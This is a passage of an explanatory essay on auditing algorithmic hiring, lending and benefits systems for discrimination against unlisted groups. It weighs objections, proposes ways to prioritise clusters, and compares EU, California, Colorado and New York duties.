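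Wachter rejects the second premise. She argues that a group can deserve protection without evidence that it is disadvantaged, because being denied a loan is the same harm whatever the model based the decision on. The US law on genetic information also protects people who have no long record of exclusion. At the CEPDISC conference, Shalom Chalson made a related argument that using an attribute can be discrimination if it provides no evidence relevant to a legitimate goal, even if the attribute is trivial. Such cases may be only slightly wrong, but Chalson thinks they matter partly because they can start a pattern of injustice.

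These views show that the second premise is too strong. The argument still works with a weaker one, that evidence of disadvantage is one of the best reasons for protecting a group. Even a legislature that agreed with Wachter or Chalson would need to learn that models were using birthdays before it could ban the practice.

### Whether anyone but an auditor could find out

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision systems, points out that people harmed by an automated decision often do not notice, because they do not know how the system reached it. Even when people do suspect something, they call it discrimination more readily the closer it is to a typical case, according to earlier research that Nada Temelkov and Valentina Di Stasio summarise in the CEPDISC abstracts. People disadvantaged for scrolling slowly, for example, have no typical case to compare with their own.

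Mann and Matzner (2020), in *Challenging Algorithmic Profiling*, use the term "emergent discrimination" for systematic disadvantage that comes from complex combinations of data with no clear link to a protected ground. Their example is a penalty on people with a certain browsing history, make of computer and taste in bands. They do not accept accuracy as a defence. Anti-discrimination law sometimes forbids people to act on a real difference, and they would extend this principle to new categories.

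They want everyone to be able to challenge an algorithm's decision and seek redress, whatever group they belong to, under broad clauses such as "other status" in the European Convention on Human Rights. This would remove the legal obstacle for members of a cluster that has no name, but they would still have to suspect that the cluster existed. Mann and Matzner suggest audits to discover when, why and how emergent discrimination occurs, although they expect opaque models to make this difficult.

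Leaks, court cases and published source code can also expose a penalty, so "only an audit" is a slight exaggeration, but someone then has to analyze the data, which amounts to an audit. A more serious problem is that auditing one company cannot show disadvantage across jobs, loans and homes. The auditor can at least save the definition of a cluster so that others can test it elsewhere. Any company with purchase data could test "bought a video game in the past five years", but an auditor of landlords could not test a pattern of scrolling, because landlords don't record it.

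The argument therefore shows that a cluster should not have to meet the legal criteria before anyone audits it. Those criteria can still matter, however, and the argument does not show that every cluster deserves an audit. Auditing every cluster is impossible anyway unless the auditor first limits which groups count.

### Less attention for historically oppressed groups

One worry about auditing AI outcomes for gamers is that it will distract people from racism and sexism. In the CEPDISC abstracts, Simone Sommer Degn and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen list a "compassion fatigue" objection to saying that minorities can discriminate against majorities, though they still use "discrimination" in that broad sense, with some limits. The objection arguably applies even better to groups the law does not list, since people may care less about discrimination if they hear that it happens to users of a particular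 browser.

Public sympathy may or may not work like this, but auditors can calculate a statistical version of the problem. New York's hiring audits make 23 comparisons by sex, race and both together. Testing every group defined by up to three of 20 yes-or-no features adds 9,920 more. If the auditor corrects for all of these comparisons at once, a racial disparity has to be much larger to count as statistically significant. The auditor can solve this by reserving most of the permitted 5% risk of a false alarm for the listed groups.

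| How the auditor uses the 5% | Gap needed for listed groups | Gap needed for other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Listed groups only | 3.1 standard errors | Not tested |
| One correction for all 9,943 groups | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 4% for listed groups, 1% for the rest | 3.1 | 4.9 |

With the split in the last row, the audit is almost as sensitive to race and sex as before. It would still find the gap of 5.5 standard errors for gamers in the hiring example.

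Splitting money and staff between cluster searches and comparisons by race and sex is harder. New York has struggled to enforce even the comparisons, so a duty to search thousands of clusters would probably make enforcement worse. Regulators should first enforce the race and sex comparisons effectively.

The objection also assumes that the lists already include the people with the strongest claims. Wachter reports Deborah Hellman's argument that health insurers should not use a history of domestic abuse to predict someone's costs, even if it predicts them well, because doing so adds to an earlier injustice. Many discrimination laws do not list survivors of abuse, but auditors have more reason to check outcomes for survivors than for gamers.

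### More profiling

To compare outcomes for gamers, an auditor has to know which people are gamers. If the employer has not recorded this, the auditor may try to guess it from other data, but that is a form of the profiling the audit is meant to protect people from. California's privacy rules treat some uses of automated processing to infer people's characteristics as a significant risk in themselves, as JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* explains.

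Guesses also distort the results. In the earlier hiring example, a tool selected 22% of 200 gamers and 43.25% of 800 others. If the auditor's guess identifies 80% of the gamers but also mislabels 10% of the others, it produces a group of 240 people, a third of whom are not gamers:

selection rate of supposed gamers = (160 × 22% + 80 × 43.25%) ÷ 240 ≈ 29.1%

selection rate of everyone else = (40 × 22% + 720 × 43.25%) ÷ 760 ≈ 42.1%

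impact ratio ≈ 0.69

The true ratio is 0.51. Unlike New York's rules, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* allows inferred data if the auditor calculates how errors in that data affect the impact ratios, which requires knowing how often the inferences are wrong.

The privacy objection is strong for groups the company does not record, such as single parents who apply for a job. An auditor could ask volunteers whether they belong to such a group or use population statistics, as the team behind the Dutch student-grant audit did for migration background. The objection is much weaker for a cluster defined by the model's own inputs. If a lender already feeds game purchases into its model, an auditor who sorts borrowers by those purchases learns nothing new about anyone. The auditor should still withhold the cluster labels from the lender's other departments and delete them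 after the audit.

### Stigma from naming a cluster

Publishing a result could also harm the people it concerns. If an audit reports that a lender rejects people who scroll slowly, other lenders may conclude that slow scrollers are bad risks and copy the rule. Customers who had never thought about how they scroll might become ashamed of it. Nobody seems to have measured whether audits have these effects.

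Leaving people unnamed also has a drawback, because it makes unequal treatment harder for them to contest. Brubaker, Fourcade and colleagues (2025), in *Comment and Reply*, discuss Greta Krippner and Daniel Hirschman's argument that classifying people can become less political if it loosens their ties to recognisable groups. Women could campaign against higher pension contributions because they knew they were paying more as women, but members of an unnamed cluster cannot do the same until someone tells them what they share.

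Auditors can reduce the risk of stigma by publishing the rule that defines the group instead of a label for a type of person. "Applicants who kept the browser installed on their device" is less likely to become an insult than a catchy name. Auditors could also share evidence of how well membership predicts default with the regulator alone, since rival lenders would want to copy it. But they should not hide the definition when people could use it to escape the penalty.

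### Comparing three rules for selecting clusters

An auditor could apply the legal criteria as they stand, choose clusters by how much harm a penalty would do, or search without a fixed list and have people review the results.

The legal criteria are good at identifying groups whose disadvantage is already well known, but they are less predictable than they look. In the CEPDISC abstracts, René Bünnagel considers whether employers can wrongfully discriminate against people with criminal records and finds that the answer depends on the definition of discrimination. If auditors examined only clusters that met the criteria, they would also exclude the nameless cluster, no matter how a model affected it.

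A harm rule needs some way to compare clusters. One simple option is to score three things from 0 to 2 and multiply them:

priority = stakes × persistence × lack of recourse

| Score | Stakes | Persistence | Lack of recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An advertisement | The penalty lasts days or weeks | People know an easy way out |
| 1 | A somewhat higher price | Months | The way out is secret or costly |
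| 2 | A job, loan, home or benefit | A year or more | No acceptable way out, or none that anyone can identify |

Multiplying the scores keeps trivial decisions off the list. A shoe advertisement that never reaches single parents scores 0 × 2 × 2 = 0, whereas adding the scores would give it 4 out of 6. The scores are only good enough for deciding what to examine first.

This rule has two weaknesses. It measures how bad a penalty would be but not whether one exists, and it can score only clusters that somebody has already thought of.

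Auditors can find clusters without a list of protected grounds by looking for specific reasons a system might fail some people. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) describes a team that compared urban and rural students because it had developed its educational software mostly with data from urban students. Another team compared fast and slow learners because its system let students work at their own pace.

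An open-ended search can find unexpected clusters, but only in the data and for the outcome the auditor gives it. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) recounts a well-known failure in US health care that shows why the outcome matters. An algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Less money had gone to Black patients than to white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

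Auditors who searched for groups whose costs the algorithm predicted badly could have found nothing wrong. Yet the people the algorithm failed included anyone who was very ill but had spent little on care, a group that discrimination law does not list. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want audits to establish who chose the algorithm's objective and what alternatives those people considered.

In the crowd audit of AI agents, people who saw the same pair of cases often disagreed about which deserved review. Reviewers should therefore explain their choices in writing and consider the same three questions for each cluster: whether the gap appears in new data, whether membership improves predictions when the model already has the legitimate factors, and how high the cluster scores for harm. Mann and Matzner would add whether the category covers people whom existing safeguards already miss, such as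 asylum seekers profiled by border authorities.

The table applies the three rules to the four test clusters when the decision is a loan.

| Cluster | Legal criteria | Harm score | Would a search find it? | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single parents | Meet most of them | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | Only if the data record family situation, and it may rank low because the group is small | Test them by name |
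| Gamers, identified by five years of purchases | Not immutable, and no good evidence of disadvantage | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | Yes, if the data record purchases | Test them whenever the model uses such data |
| Users of a default browser | Meet none that would justify protection | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 if the rule is secret, 0 if applicants know it | Easily, because one feature defines them | Ask the lender to drop or disclose the rule, and audit it otherwise |
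| Nameless cluster | Nobody can apply most of them | 2 × (0 to 2) × 2 = 0 to 8 | Only by clustering behavioural data | Measure the gap, check whether it lasts, and demand a reason |

Gamers score as high as single parents because past purchases are as hard to change as parenthood. If the lender counted only current play, the gamers' score would fall to 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. The score of 0 for browser users who know the rule applies to a typical applicant, who can switch browsers, although a few applicants cannot.

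None of the three rules is good enough alone, but an auditor can use each for a different purpose. The stakes should determine which systems get a thorough audit. For a tool that only chooses shoe advertisements, testing the groups listed in discrimination law is probably enough. In a thorough audit, the auditor should always test the listed groups, then any group there is a specific reason to worry about, and then search the rest. The auditor can use persistence and recourse to decide which of the search results people review first.

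### Duties beyond listed grounds

Some laws already require organisations to consider people whom discrimination law does not list. The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment for certain high-risk systems. This applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They have to identify the groups that the system is likely to affect, the risks to those groups, and what they will do if something goes wrong. The groups don't have to be protected by discrimination law, so a welfare agency could list single parents or people in debt. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the Act encourages the participation of affected groups only "where appropriate".

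The EU has postponed these duties. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI built into regulated products, so the assessment of a credit or benefits system will be required from 2 December 2027.

EU data protection law has required a similar assessment since 2018. An organisation must carry it out before processing personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. The law's examples of high-risk processing include profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Unlike the AI Act's assessment, this one also covers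 private employers. It does not require them to calculate how often the system rejects each group, or to publish the result.

California's privacy regulations, in effect since January 2026, are similar. The California Privacy Protection Agency considers it a significant privacy risk when a business uses automated technology to make significant decisions without human involvement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025), the business must complete a risk assessment before it starts doing so, regularly send the agency information about its assessments, and hand over the full reports if the agency or the state attorney general demands them.

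The National Law Review lists discrimination, loss of autonomy, surveillance and damage to reputation among the negative effects to consider. Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements* adds economic harm. A gamer who pays more for a loan could suffer economic harm without belonging to any protected group. But because the business assesses its own system, it may never consider gamers.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required impact assessments. Its replacement drops them, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports, and provides individual rights instead. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by x.AI could delay it.

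The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential public services, with some exemptions. If an automated tool materially influences a decision against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what role the tool played. The person can then ask which categories of data it used, correct factual errors, and request a review by a trained human with the authority to overrule the tool. The company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and it does not have to correct predictions or scores.

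These rights do not depend on belonging to a listed group, so they come close to Mann and Matzner's demand for redress for everyone. A browser user might learn that a lender used browser data, but not necessarily that her browser counted against her. The law also counts a price as an adverse outcome if it is much worse than what "similarly situated" people get and is likely to limit access to a service. But it does not require companies to make that comparison across groups. Companies have to keep records for three years, but the law's examples of these records do not include outcomes, only version numbers, change logs and records of changes made to reduce risks.

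The Colorado law excludes technologies used for fraud prevention, which might exempt a score like Rotterdam's. Only the attorney general can enforce the new rights, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The state set aside $46,190 for this work in the first budget year, assuming it needs less than half of one full-time post.

| Duty | Covers unlisted groups? | Requires outcomes for each group? |
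|---|---|---|
| EU fundamental-rights assessment, from December 2027 | Yes | No |
| EU data-protection assessment | Yes | No |
| California risk assessment | Yes | No |
| Colorado explanation and human review, from January 2027 | Yes, one person at a time | No |
| New York City hiring audit | No | Yes, by sex and race |

The easiest way to close this gap would be to add figures to the assessments that already cover everyone. A lender that must describe the risks to affected groups could also search for the worst-off clusters and report their selection rates. This would not require a new protected ground, and the lender would already have most of the data.
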